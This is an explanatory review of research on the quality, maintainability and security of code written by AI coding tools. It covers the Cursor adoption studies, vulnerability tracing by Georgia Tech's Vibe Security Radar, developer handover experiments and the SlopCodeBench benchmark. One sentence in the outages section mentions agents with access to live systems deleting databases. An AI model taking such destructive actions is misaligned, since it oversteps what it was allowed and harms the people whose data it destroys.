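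The researchers then looked for projects in the same programming language that had been about as likely to adopt Cursor, judging by their age, activity and growth over the previous months. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects. They recorded every project's monthly figures up to August 2025 and analysed them with a method called *difference-in-differences*. An invented example with static-analysis warnings shows the idea:

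| | Warnings in February | Warnings in August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts Cursor in March | 1,000 | 1,400 | +40% |
| Similar project without Cursor | 800 | 880 | +10% |

The project without Cursor also collected more warnings, perhaps because it grew. If the project that adopted Cursor had followed the same trend, it would have had 1,100 warnings in August. It had 1,400, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 300 extra warnings, or 27%.

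The estimate is correct only if the two projects would have changed in the same way without Cursor. If the first team installed Cursor because it was about to rewrite its product, some of the 300 warnings come from the rewrite. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without Cursor, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. He and colleagues found no significant sign of this in any of their measures.

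With hundreds of projects adopting in different months, the real calculation uses a statistical model to predict each adopter's figures without Cursor. The average effects after adoption were as follows, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors:

| Measure | Estimated effect of Cursor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
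| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity persisted. Complexity was measured with a score from SonarQube, a static-analysis tool. The score rises with features that make code hard to follow, such as a condition inside a loop inside another condition. The paper's discussion twice gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, but its introduction and results support the higher figure.

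The estimate for duplicated lines is compatible with no change, but this doesn't necessarily contradict GitClear, because the two measure duplication differently. SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens (small units such as names and symbols), while GitClear counts five lines. The study also measured duplication across the whole codebase, where old code dilutes any change. Suppose 5% of a 100,000-line project is duplicated, and an agent adds 10,000 lines, of which 10% are duplicated. The overall density rises only to about 5.5%, a relative increase of 9%. That increase is well within the study's interval, so agents could have doubled the rate of duplication in new code without producing a significant result.

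The instruction file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it. If the warnings and complexity came from Cursor, the effects should be stronger in projects that used it more. They were stronger where the people who had edited Cursor's files wrote at least 80% of commits, and in months when developers were still updating those files. They were weaker, though still present, in very active projects. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to the usual practice of the time, which already included some AI.

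### More code or worse code

A project that grows faster will collect more warnings even if its new code is as good as the old. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model to the monthly data from all the projects, adjusting for each project's size and its figures for the previous month. Size explained most of the increase in warnings. In this model, 10% more code went with about 8% more warnings, and Cursor had no detectable effect beyond that. Cursor still increased complexity by about 9% after the adjustment for size, with an interval from roughly 3% to 16%.

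So the agent's code apparently didn't have more warnings per line, but it was harder to follow. The finding on warnings is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the first model also adjusted for lines of code, according to the paper, but still attributed 30% more warnings to Cursor. The second model measures the effect against the previous month's level, which may explain part of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

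*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) reports an even closer link between size and structural problems. In whole programs built by a team of AI agents, the amount of code predicted the number of structural flaws almost perfectly. Some link is inevitable, because a longer program has more places for a flaw. Programs that ran were as likely to be badly structured as programs that failed, and more detailed requirements didn't help. The paper also cites an earlier study by Santa Molison and colleagues in which AI-written solutions had fewer SonarQube issues than human ones. Zhu and colleagues object that such counts mix trivial formatting problems with serious structural flaws.

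He and colleagues also used the second model to test whether warnings and complexity slow later work. With the model's other variables held constant, projects with more of either added fewer lines in the following month. The paper states that doubling complexity cuts new lines by 64.5% and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%, but its table of results implies smaller effects. The coefficient for complexity is −0.718. If complexity and new lines are both on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's other calculations assume, doubling complexity multiplies new lines by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, a drop of 39%. The same calculation for warnings gives a drop of 33%.

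Either way, the slowdown is too small to explain why the early gain vanished. Based on the table's coefficients, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the next month's new lines by about 22%. Complexity would have to rise to more than four times its old level to cancel Cursor's estimated boost. He and colleagues accept that something else must have contributed, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and used it less. New lines are a crude measure of progress, since a developer who spends a month merging duplicated functions may add hardly any.

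### What happened to the issues in 302,579 AI commits

The Cursor study measured whole projects and couldn't identify which lines the agent had written. Liu and colleagues, whose count of issues in AI-written code appeared earlier, studied individual commits. They ran static-analysis tools on every affected file before and after each of 302,579 AI-authored commits in 6,299 projects. They counted an issue as introduced by a commit if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each of these issues was still in the latest version of the project.

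Of the 464,900 trackable issues, 22.7% were still in the code when the study ended. Some of the others disappeared quickly. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that silently ignored every error, and somebody fixed it within hours. An unused variable in Stirling-PDF lasted a day. But a web request that Devin wrote in December 2024 had no time limit, so the program could wait forever for a server that never answers, and that request was still in its project at the end of the study.

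The share of issues that remained hardly depended on their age. It was 21.3% for those less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. Taken literally, these figures mean that nearly four in five issues disappear within three months, but the line-survival studies found that developers had changed only about a quarter of agent lines after much longer periods.

Part of the explanation may be that many of these issues never reached accepted code. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, including side branches where developers try out changes before a merge. If a reviewer rejected the branch, or somebody fixed the issue before merging, the issue would count as gone because it was missing from the latest version. The share that remained among issues in accepted code could therefore be well above 22.7%.

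A manual check also points to a higher survival rate. Two of the researchers examined 99 issues from a sample of AI commits, and the paper's accuracy statistics imply that 48 had survived. The difference may arise because some commits introduce hundreds of issues at once. Later deleting a file with that many issues greatly lowers the survival rate in the full data, but has less effect on a sample spread over many commits. The same check found that about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms.

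Liu and colleagues also counted how many existing issues the AI commits removed. The commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). However, they introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed, and added more correctness errors than they removed. The paper suggests that smells follow simple patterns that AI tools can clean up easily, while security requires understanding how the program works.

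That explanation is plausible, but the study counted removals more readily than new issues. A new issue counted as introduced only if it was on a changed line, while any old issue that disappeared counted as fixed, even if the commit had deleted the whole feature containing it. The study's three research questions also don't involve human code. Most growing projects accumulate security warnings, so human commits may well introduce more than they fix too. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the human ratio in the same projects, which could be higher or lower.

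The study reports that 27,677 AI commits, or 9.1% of the total, introduced at least one issue. It also gives a rate for each tool, ranging from 17.4% for GitHub Copilot to 29.1% for Gemini. These figures can't all be right if they describe the same commits, because the overall rate would then be at least 17.4%, or at least 52,000 commits. The paper may have calculated the rates for individual tools from a smaller group of commits, but it doesn't explain the difference. The average number of issues per commit for each tool does add up to the published total, so the problem seems to affect only the percentages.

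Liu and colleagues emphasise that the number of surviving issues kept climbing and passed 100,000 by February 2026. This total depends on how many AI commits carried an explicit mark, such as Claude's name as co-author, because the researchers could identify no others. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits with such marks in a separate set of widely used software packages rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from developers who declared AI assistance. Some of them may have used AI before and only started to say so, which would make AI-written code appear to grow faster than it did.

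### A company that doubled its output

The decline after two months in the Cursor projects did not recur in the same first author's large study of one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit how much anyone could use them.

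Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience, nearly doubling by the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's pull requests before and after their first use of AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for other influences. The extra pull requests were larger on average and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company had labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

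He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverted stayed flat, and so did fixes after the merge. This is some of the best evidence that a company can produce far more code with AI without a visible fall in quality. The study uses one company's private code and the AI tools' own logs of who used them, and it covers newer models than the Cursor study.

A flat revert rate still means more faults when output doubles. A team that used to merge 100 pull requests a month and revert two would now merge 200 and revert four. People also have to notice a fault before they can revert it, and fewer people were looking closely. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Output per person approached double only in April 2026, the last month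 of the data, so faults in the code from the busiest period had almost no time to surface.

Reverts also don't measure duplication or complexity. The company's codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. If its warnings grew with size as they did in the Cursor projects, it would have about 50% more of them, even if reverts didn't increase. The gains were also concentrated in repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. Complexity may take longer to slow down work in a young codebase, where developers have less old code to understand.

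### Small and large projects

The effects of AI may also depend on project size. Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, studied 1,091 open-source Python projects with an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes after a given date. After generative AI became widespread, code debt, which covers problems in the code itself, grew faster in small and medium projects but remained stable in large ones. Architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program depend on each other, fell faster than before in large projects, but design debt, which lies between these two levels, increased.

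This pattern fits the Cursor study, where most projects were small and the effects were weaker in very active ones. Large projects may have stricter reviews and more automatic checks. But a change in trend at a given date could have other causes, as with GitClear's yearly figures. The comparison between small and large projects is somewhat more informative, because an outside cause would have to affect the two groups differently.

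Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026), a report by a company that assesses software quality, finds AI-written code less maintainable than human code, especially in large systems. Both this and Niemeyer and Wessel's seemingly opposite result could be correct, because Niemeyer and Wessel measured whole projects and Software Improvement Group rated the AI-written code. The company attributes only 1.9% of the business code now in use to AI. At that share, even if AI-written code had twice as many problems per line as the rest, a system would have only about 2% more problems in total.

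The studies also use different definitions of debt. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on technical debt from AI-assisted programming, 73 of them blogs, industry reports and other informal publications, and found no standard benchmark for measuring it. They also cite earlier comparisons in which tools for detecting technical debt disagreed about what counts as debt, even in human-written software, so one tool can show a project improving while another shows it getting worse over the same period.

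## Vulnerabilities and outages traced to AI-written code

A published vulnerability is stronger evidence of a latent defect than a duplicated function or a static-analysis warning, which may never harm anyone. It means somebody has found a security flaw in software that was already released. These flaws usually get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or in a similar database such as GitHub's. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, tries to identify the ones that AI coding tools introduced.

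Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a news release from April 2026, reported 74 confirmed vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, 14 of them critical and 25 of high severity. About 18 were from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, including 35 from March. Georgia Tech's tracker page later listed 78, published between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, gives the same total and end date. The researchers had apparently stopped updating the public count by then, so the lack of newer cases doesn't mean that AI tools stopped introducing vulnerabilities.

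### From a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

According to the method page of Vibe Security Radar, the tracing works roughly like this:

1. The Radar downloads security advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed the vulnerability, first through links in the advisory and then by searching GitHub.
3. A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was and which files matter. The Radar then runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flawed code.
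4. It checks that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or the email address of a tool's bot.
5. If it finds a sign, the language model judges whether the commit really caused the vulnerability, and the Radar drops the case if the model considers this unlikely.

Most advisories drop out at the second step. Of the 46,831 the Radar had scanned, only 24%, or about 11,200, came with a fix.

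The third step works best when a fix replaces faulty lines. If the fix only adds lines, like the ownership check missing from the invoice function, there is no old line on which to run `git blame`. Researchers can run it on the surrounding lines instead, but those may come from a different commit than the one that introduced the flaw. The method page doesn't explain how the Radar handles such fixes. `git blame` can also point to an agent that only moved or reformatted a human's faulty line, which is one reason for the check in the fifth step.

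An AI signature on a commit doesn't prove that the AI wrote the faulty line, because a developer may have edited the code first. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which uses similar signs to study who repairs vulnerabilities, therefore treats a signature as evidence only that an agent took part in the commit.

The last step depends on the language model's judgment. According to the method page, this model is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that may misjudge borderline cases. The newest entries on the Radar's list were instead verified with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Neither page gives an error rate.

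### An allowlist that let everyone in

One of the cases is CVE-2026-31998, a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people control through chat apps. The Radar attributes the flaw to Claude Code. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can set an allowlist of people who may give it instructions. In the Synology Chat plugin, an empty allowlist let in everyone who could send a message there, when it should have let in no one, so an outsider could make the agent act on the owner's behalf.

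The following made-up function, which is not OpenClaw's actual code, shows how easily this can happen:

```
def may_instruct(user, allowed_users):
    if allowed_users and user not in allowed_users:
        return False
    return True
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the function skips the check when the allowlist is empty. A test with one listed and one unlisted user passes, and only a test with an empty list would reveal the flaw. An owner could easily switch the allowlist on before adding any names, but a developer might not think to test that case because an empty allowlist seems pointless.

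OpenClaw uses dates as version numbers, and the entry for this flaw lists only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 as affected. A maintainer must therefore have merged the code by about February 22, and the next version presumably fixed it. The vulnerability was on the Radar's list by March 24, but the list doesn't include the dates when the agent wrote the code, a maintainer merged it or somebody reported the flaw. If the version numbers match the release dates, new releases contained the flaw for only a few days, although anyone who didn't update remained exposed.

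Many entries contain even less information. Another OpenClaw flaw affects all versions "prior to 2026.3.2", which could mean that it existed for a week or since the project began. The Radar must identify the commit that introduced each flaw to trace it, so it could also publish the flaw's age, which would be more useful than the total for judging how long such defects stay hidden.

The 78 cases also vary in how much harm they could do. In MyTube, a stranger could become an administrator by registering a passkey. To exploit a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, an attacker needs physical access to the chip and a way to disturb its calculations. The Radar attributes the MyTube flaw to Claude Code and the wolfSSL one to Devin.

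Devin also introduced a flaw in pdfme, according to the Radar. An attacker could supply a small compressed file that expands until the program runs out of memory. Devin's one huge pull request in the line-survival data was also to pdfme, and developers left most of its lines unchanged. The Radar's list doesn't show whether the flaw was in those lines. If it was, the faulty code would have counted as durable in a survival study until somebody fixed it.

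### What the count misses

The total covers only flaws that somebody found, published and fixed in public code, and only if the AI tool left a trace. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, estimates the true number at five to ten times that total, or roughly 400 to 700, based partly on OpenClaw. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the project has over 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but that its developers removed most of the AI signatures. The Radar could confirm only about 20 cases there.

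The estimate of 400 to 700 cases is an informed guess, because the share of cases the Radar misses is uncertain. If AI had written all the faulty code in OpenClaw, the Radar would have detected about one case in fifteen. But OpenClaw is an unusual project, and nobody knows how many of its other flaws people introduced. The Radar should miss far fewer cases in projects that keep AI signatures.

OpenClaw accounts for more than a quarter of the Radar's cases, including five of the ten most recent on the Radar's page. A burst of attention to one popular project can therefore change the monthly count a lot.

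Many flaws never reach a public database, but an audit can find some of them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used several AI agents to examine the code of real vibe-coded applications, then removed duplicates and validated the findings. To show whether such applications are less secure than others, researchers would have to audit comparable human-written ones in the same way.

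Missing signatures also make it impossible to compare tools. In March, the Radar attributed 27 of the 35 cases to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Cursor and Aether, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Hanqing Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. The Radar attributed none of the March cases to Codex, but this is almost no evidence that Codex writes safer code, because hardly any Codex commits carry a recognisable mark.

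Georgia Tech wants to recognise AI-written code by its style, but this may be difficult. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared agent commits with human commits from the same projects and period, and found the largest differences in the length of the commit messages. A developer who rewrites the message to remove a signature would also remove much of this clue. The differences between agents and humans were less consistent in the code itself. For example, Claude Code and Copilot changed more lines per file than humans did, but there was no clear difference for Cursor.

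A style detector would also need to be very accurate. Suppose AI wrote 5% of all functions, and the detector flags every one but also wrongly flags 5% of human functions. Out of 1,000 functions, it would flag 50 AI-written ones and about 48 human ones. Nearly half of the vulnerabilities it attributed to AI could then be human mistakes.

### More cases without a higher rate

The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March. The count for all of March was probably higher. But the count can rise because developers commit more AI-written code, even if that code is as safe as before. Suppose one in every 100,000 AI commits introduces a vulnerability that later becomes public. A month with a million AI commits would eventually produce 10 published vulnerabilities, and a month with five million would produce 50.

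AI use grew quickly. Hanqing Zhao told The Register that Claude Code alone had made over 15 million commits on GitHub and appeared in more than 4% of all public commits. He also said that a year earlier most developers used AI to complete lines, but many now have it write entire projects and barely read the result. This change could also raise the risk per line, but the count doesn't separate that effect from the growth in volume.

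People are also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its 2026 forecast, mainly because AI tools have become good at finding flaws. If these tools search new projects more than old ones, they'll find more flaws in AI-written code even if the code hasn't become worse.

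The small total doesn't show that AI-written code is safe either. The 74 cases made up only 0.17% of the advisories scanned at the time, far below Claude Code's 4% share of commits. Hanqing Zhao argues that AI code can't possibly be that much safer, so the low number must reflect gaps in detection. He is right to reject the comparison, but it has other flaws besides missing signatures.

First, the Radar can trace only advisories with a fix. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those, which reduces the gap from 24-fold to about sixfold. Second, the 4% is a share of recent commits, whereas many vulnerabilities are found in code that is years old. The count is therefore compatible with AI code being either more or less risky than human code, depending on the age of the code in the vulnerability reports. Suppose AI's share of new code rose steadily from zero to 4% over the past year. If new reports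 are spread evenly over code from the past five years, AI code that was as risky as human code would account for 0.4% of them, so the Radar's 0.7% would suggest that AI code is riskier. If they are spread over only the past two years of code, the expected share is 1%, and 0.7% would suggest that AI code is less risky.

### The missing denominator

To compare vulnerability rates, researchers would need to know how much AI-written and human-written code was in use, and for how long. Suppose a group of projects contains a million lines of agent-written code, in use for six months, and four million lines of human-written code, in use for two years. People have found 3 vulnerabilities in the agent code and 24 in the human code. The agent code has half a million line-years of use and the human code has eight million, so the rates are 6 and 3 per million line-years. The agent code has the higher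 rate, even though people found eight times as many vulnerabilities in the human code.

Even this calculation assumes that people searched both kinds of code equally hard and that flaws are as likely to be found in the first six months as later. A better study would compare code of the same age in the same projects and account for what the code does. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which used a detector to identify AI code in 1,000 leading GitHub projects, found it concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine work, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. A flaw in a test file rarely endangers users, so a simple rate of flaws per line could make AI code look safer than it is.

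No study has yet calculated such a rate for published vulnerabilities, as far as the public evidence shows, but several have calculated rates for related problems. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents in real projects, ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted new security findings in the files the commit had changed. The results per 1,000 committed lines were:

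| Type of commit | New security findings |
|---|---|
| Vibe-coded | 0.47 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 |
| Human only | 0.12 |

The rate for vibe-coded commits is almost four times the human rate. Xia and Miller found a difference of only 14% with the same scanner, but their agent group included code that developers had supervised closely. The rate for collaborative commits in *SWE-chat* is about 25% above the human rate, which is much closer to their result. How closely people supervise the agent may therefore matter more than whether they use one, although people may also choose vibe coding for projects where they care less about security.

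Liu and colleagues found that AI commits introduced more security issues than they fixed, but their study had no human comparison. *SWE-chat* includes one, and its human-only commits also introduced more security issues than they fixed, so this pattern is not specific to AI.

Scanner findings include many false alarms, however. Security fixes are closer to confirmed vulnerabilities, and Xia and Miller estimate that lines written by agents receive security fixes at a 20% higher rate than lines written by humans. The confidence interval runs from 18% lower to 75% higher, so agent code could be slightly safer than human code or much less safe.

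*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, suggests that some AI agents' commits introduce bugs less often than human commits, though it covers bugs in general. For each file in which a human had fixed a bug, the study identified who made the previous commit to that file. If AI made 30% of a project's commits, and bugs followed AI and human commits equally often, AI should have made about 30% of these previous commits. The actual share was 0.33 times the expected one for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 times for the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider. The last commit to a file did not necessarily introduce the bug, but in 357 cases that the researchers checked, tracing the exact lines gave the same answer 99% of the time.

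This is a large difference in favour of AI, but other causes could explain much of it. The census counted only bugs fixed by humans, whereas in Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. Also, if a project used no AI until last month, nearly all its past bug fixes must follow human commits, even if AI now makes most of the commits. Unless the calculation excludes that earlier period, it will make AI look safer than it is.

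### The same flaw in many projects

A rate per line also doesn't show whether the flaws are independent. Hanqing Zhao points out in Georgia Tech's release that millions of developers use the same models, so the same mistake can appear in many unrelated projects. An attacker who finds it in one project can search for it in the others. *AI Code in the Wild* provides some support for this, as it found nearly identical insecure code in projects with no shared maintainers. People also copy insecure code from one another, for instance from online tutorials, so the problem isn't new. But if AI makes it more common, AI-written code could carry more risk than human-written code with the same number of flaws per line, because one discovery would expose many projects at once.

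### Outages and vendor surveys

Outages are harder to trace than vulnerabilities because they mostly involve private code, and no public catalogue links each outage to the faulty commit and its fix. To make a convincing case, the company would have to identify the change that caused the failure, show that an AI tool wrote it, and explain why nobody caught the fault before release. No outage appears to have a public record this complete. Database deletions by agents with access to a live system are different, because the damage comes from the agent's actions rather than from a latent defect in accepted code.

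Even with full records, people may disagree about what caused an outage. Suppose the invoice function's crash on drafts took down a company's billing service. The company could blame the agent's code, the missing test, or its own decision to release the change to every customer at once. All three would have contributed, but a company that sells AI tools would have reason to emphasise the last two.

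Surveys are a poor substitute for records of incidents traced to AI-written code. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, and Undo, which sells debugging tools, both published surveys on AI-written code in 2026. Both companies benefit if customers worry about faults that appear after release. Their results may still be accurate, but even if many respondents reported an incident linked to AI code, that would be weak evidence that such code fails more often.

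Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and uses AI for 10% of its code. If AI code causes incidents as often as human code, the chance that at least one of the 20 involves AI code is 88%. If AI code causes them half as often, the chance is still 66%. Most companies like this one would therefore truthfully report an AI-linked incident even if AI had made their software more reliable. A useful survey would collect the number of incidents from AI-written and human-written code, and the amount of each the company had in use. Many respondents probably couldn't provide these figures because their companies don't record which code an AI tool wrote.

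## Experiments in which someone has to extend the code later

Experiments can directly measure how much trouble AI-written code causes later. Researchers take code that has already passed its tests, ask somebody to change it, and record how long the change takes and what breaks. In the studies of real projects, researchers had to infer the later trouble from repairs, warnings and published vulnerabilities.

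### Developers who took over a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Participants worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines with some deliberately untidy code. In the first task, they added time as a criterion to the recipe search, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each took over one of those solutions and added cost as another criterion, without AI.

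The researchers did not randomise the first task. Developers who liked working with AI used it, and the others did not, because people forced to work in an unfamiliar way might have broken the rules. Of the 75 developers who finished the second task, 40 had been randomly assigned code from the AI users and 35 had been assigned code written without AI. If AI-assisted code is harder to change, the group of 40 should have been slower or produced worse results.

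Besides time, Borg and colleagues measured how much of the code the tests ran (test coverage), how productive the developers felt, and CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when a file contains code smells. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where the lead author works.

| Measure in the second task | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
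| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) |
| Mean perceived productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In a second analysis, the researchers estimated the effect of taking over code from a habitual AI user. The next developer was about 13% faster on average, but the interval runs from 46% faster to 33% slower. CodeHealth was 0.10 points higher (interval 0.02 to 0.19), a real but tiny advantage for the AI-assisted code.

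### What 75 developers can and can't rule out

The experiment would almost certainly have shown it if AI-assisted code had doubled the time needed for the next change, so an effect that large is unlikely. But the interval for time includes a slowdown of up to 38 minutes, about 22% of the other group's median, so a slowdown of a fifth is still compatible with the data.

A slowdown of that size could cancel the time saved in the first task, where the AI users' median time was 30.7% shorter. Suppose every task takes three hours without AI. The assistant then saves 55 minutes once, but a 22% slowdown adds 40 minutes to every later change, so the saving is gone after two changes. If there is no slowdown, the team keeps the 55 minutes. The experiment's results are compatible with both cases.

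Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second task. They calculate that with 75, the study had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The 75 solutions also built on only 51 different starting solutions, because some went to two or more developers. Results from developers who started from the same code are not fully independent, so the intervals are probably a little too narrow.

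The times are noisy too. About half the participants did not finish in one sitting, and the researchers mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. In the statistical model, taking breaks almost tripled the time spent on the second task, far more than any plausible effect of the earlier developer's tools.

Only a third of the developers assigned to the second task submitted a valid solution. Each first-task solution went to about three people, and roughly a third of them finished whether or not the code was AI-assisted. There is therefore no sign that people gave up more often on AI-assisted code, a difference that would have hidden a problem with it.

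The narrow interval for CodeHealth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score averages every file in the project and old code dilutes any difference, as it did for duplication in the Cursor projects. The groups differed more on individual code smells. Among the 40 developers who took over AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of the 35 in the other group. Seven developers in the first group wrote a long compound condition, compared with one in the second. Typically, the search code already checked whether the user had entered a text and a time, and the next developer extended that condition to check for a cost too.

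On the other hand, the developers who took over code written without AI more often passed loose numbers and strings between many small methods (26% versus 8%), which is also a code smell. The study compared many smells, so some differences would appear by chance. Still, the results suggest that the structure of the first developer's code influences what the second developer writes, even if a single change is too short for the effect to measurably slow the second developer down.

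The task was short. One participant thought the code changes themselves had taken less than five minutes, and the median developer in the AI group added 57 lines. Most of the work was getting to know the program and the Java tools.

The AI assistants used in the experiment date from late 2024. GitHub Copilot was the most common, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. The closest case was a Java beginner who had the AI do as much as it could and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. That solution had one of the highest CodeHealth scores in the study, but the next developer would have had a much larger program to read. Today an agent might write such a solution in one session, and the developer who takes it over would probably use an agent too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about code that agents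 write for other agents to change.

### A search tool built in five rounds

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents have to extend their own code several times. The benchmark contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 rounds. In each round, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, which check only the program's external behaviour. The agent can organise the code however it likes, and has to work with the result in the next round.

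One of the problems is a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It must also handle JavaScript and C++.
3. Users can search by structure, for example for any call to a given function, whatever its arguments are.
4. Users can select parts of the code by more elaborate rules, and the tool can automatically rewrite what it finds.
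5. It must also handle Go, Rust and Java.

In the first round, an agent could write "if the file name ends in .py" wherever the tool deals with a file, or it could keep a list of languages in one place and have the rest of the program use it. Both versions pass the same tests, so a benchmark with a single change would give them the same score. In the second and fifth rounds, the version with repeated checks needs edits all over the program, while the version with the list mostly needs new entries in the list.

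The third round tests the design differently, because searching by structure requires the tool to parse the code, which a program built around text patterns isn't designed to do. In one agent's solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth round. It looped over the search rules with a separate branch for each kind of rule, and the branches for newer kinds contained further nested loops and conditions.

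### From 38 lines to 240

The paper documents the growth of a single function most fully in another problem, forge, which has eight rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line `main` function that used a standard Python component to read the options users type after the program's name, such as `--role admin`. That component also accepts the spelling `--role=admin` without extra work.

By the eighth round, the agent had thrown the component out and was reading the options by hand. In simplified form, the code for one option looked like this:

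```
if word == "--role":
    role = words[position + 1]
    position += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.split("=", 1)[1]
    position += 1
```

The function repeated this pair of branches for each of seven options, so allowing a third spelling would take seven separate edits. The function was now 240 lines long, and its *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through the code, had risen in every round, from 13 to 92.

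Orlanski and colleagues summarise such changes with two scores. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function counts with a weight of

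complexity × √(lines of code).

Suppose a program has five functions of 25 lines each. One has complexity 16, so its weight is 16 × √25 = 80, and the other four have complexity 4, so each has a weight of 20. The complex function accounts for 80 of the total weight of 160, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to that function, which grows to complexity 24 and 36 lines, it accounts for 144 of 224 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent instead writes a separate function with complexity 8 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 42%.

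### What happened over the rounds

None of the 15 models tested in detail solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the rounds. This strict measure includes all the tests from earlier rounds, so a mistake in round two can also make a model fail rounds three, four and five. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the rounds when only the current round's tests counted, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted, which cover what the specification explicitly describes.

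Across the models, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which all core tests passed | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate on hidden tests of other functions | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Pass rate on tests of error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

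Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. The average cost of a round more than doubled.

The experiment can't show whether the agents failed because their code was untidy, since the tasks also get harder in later rounds. Searching by structure is more difficult than searching for exact text, even for an agent that starts from perfect code. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to give some agents a clean program at the start of the last round and compare their results with those of agents that continued from their own code. They never replaced an agent's code because they wanted its early decisions to have consequences.

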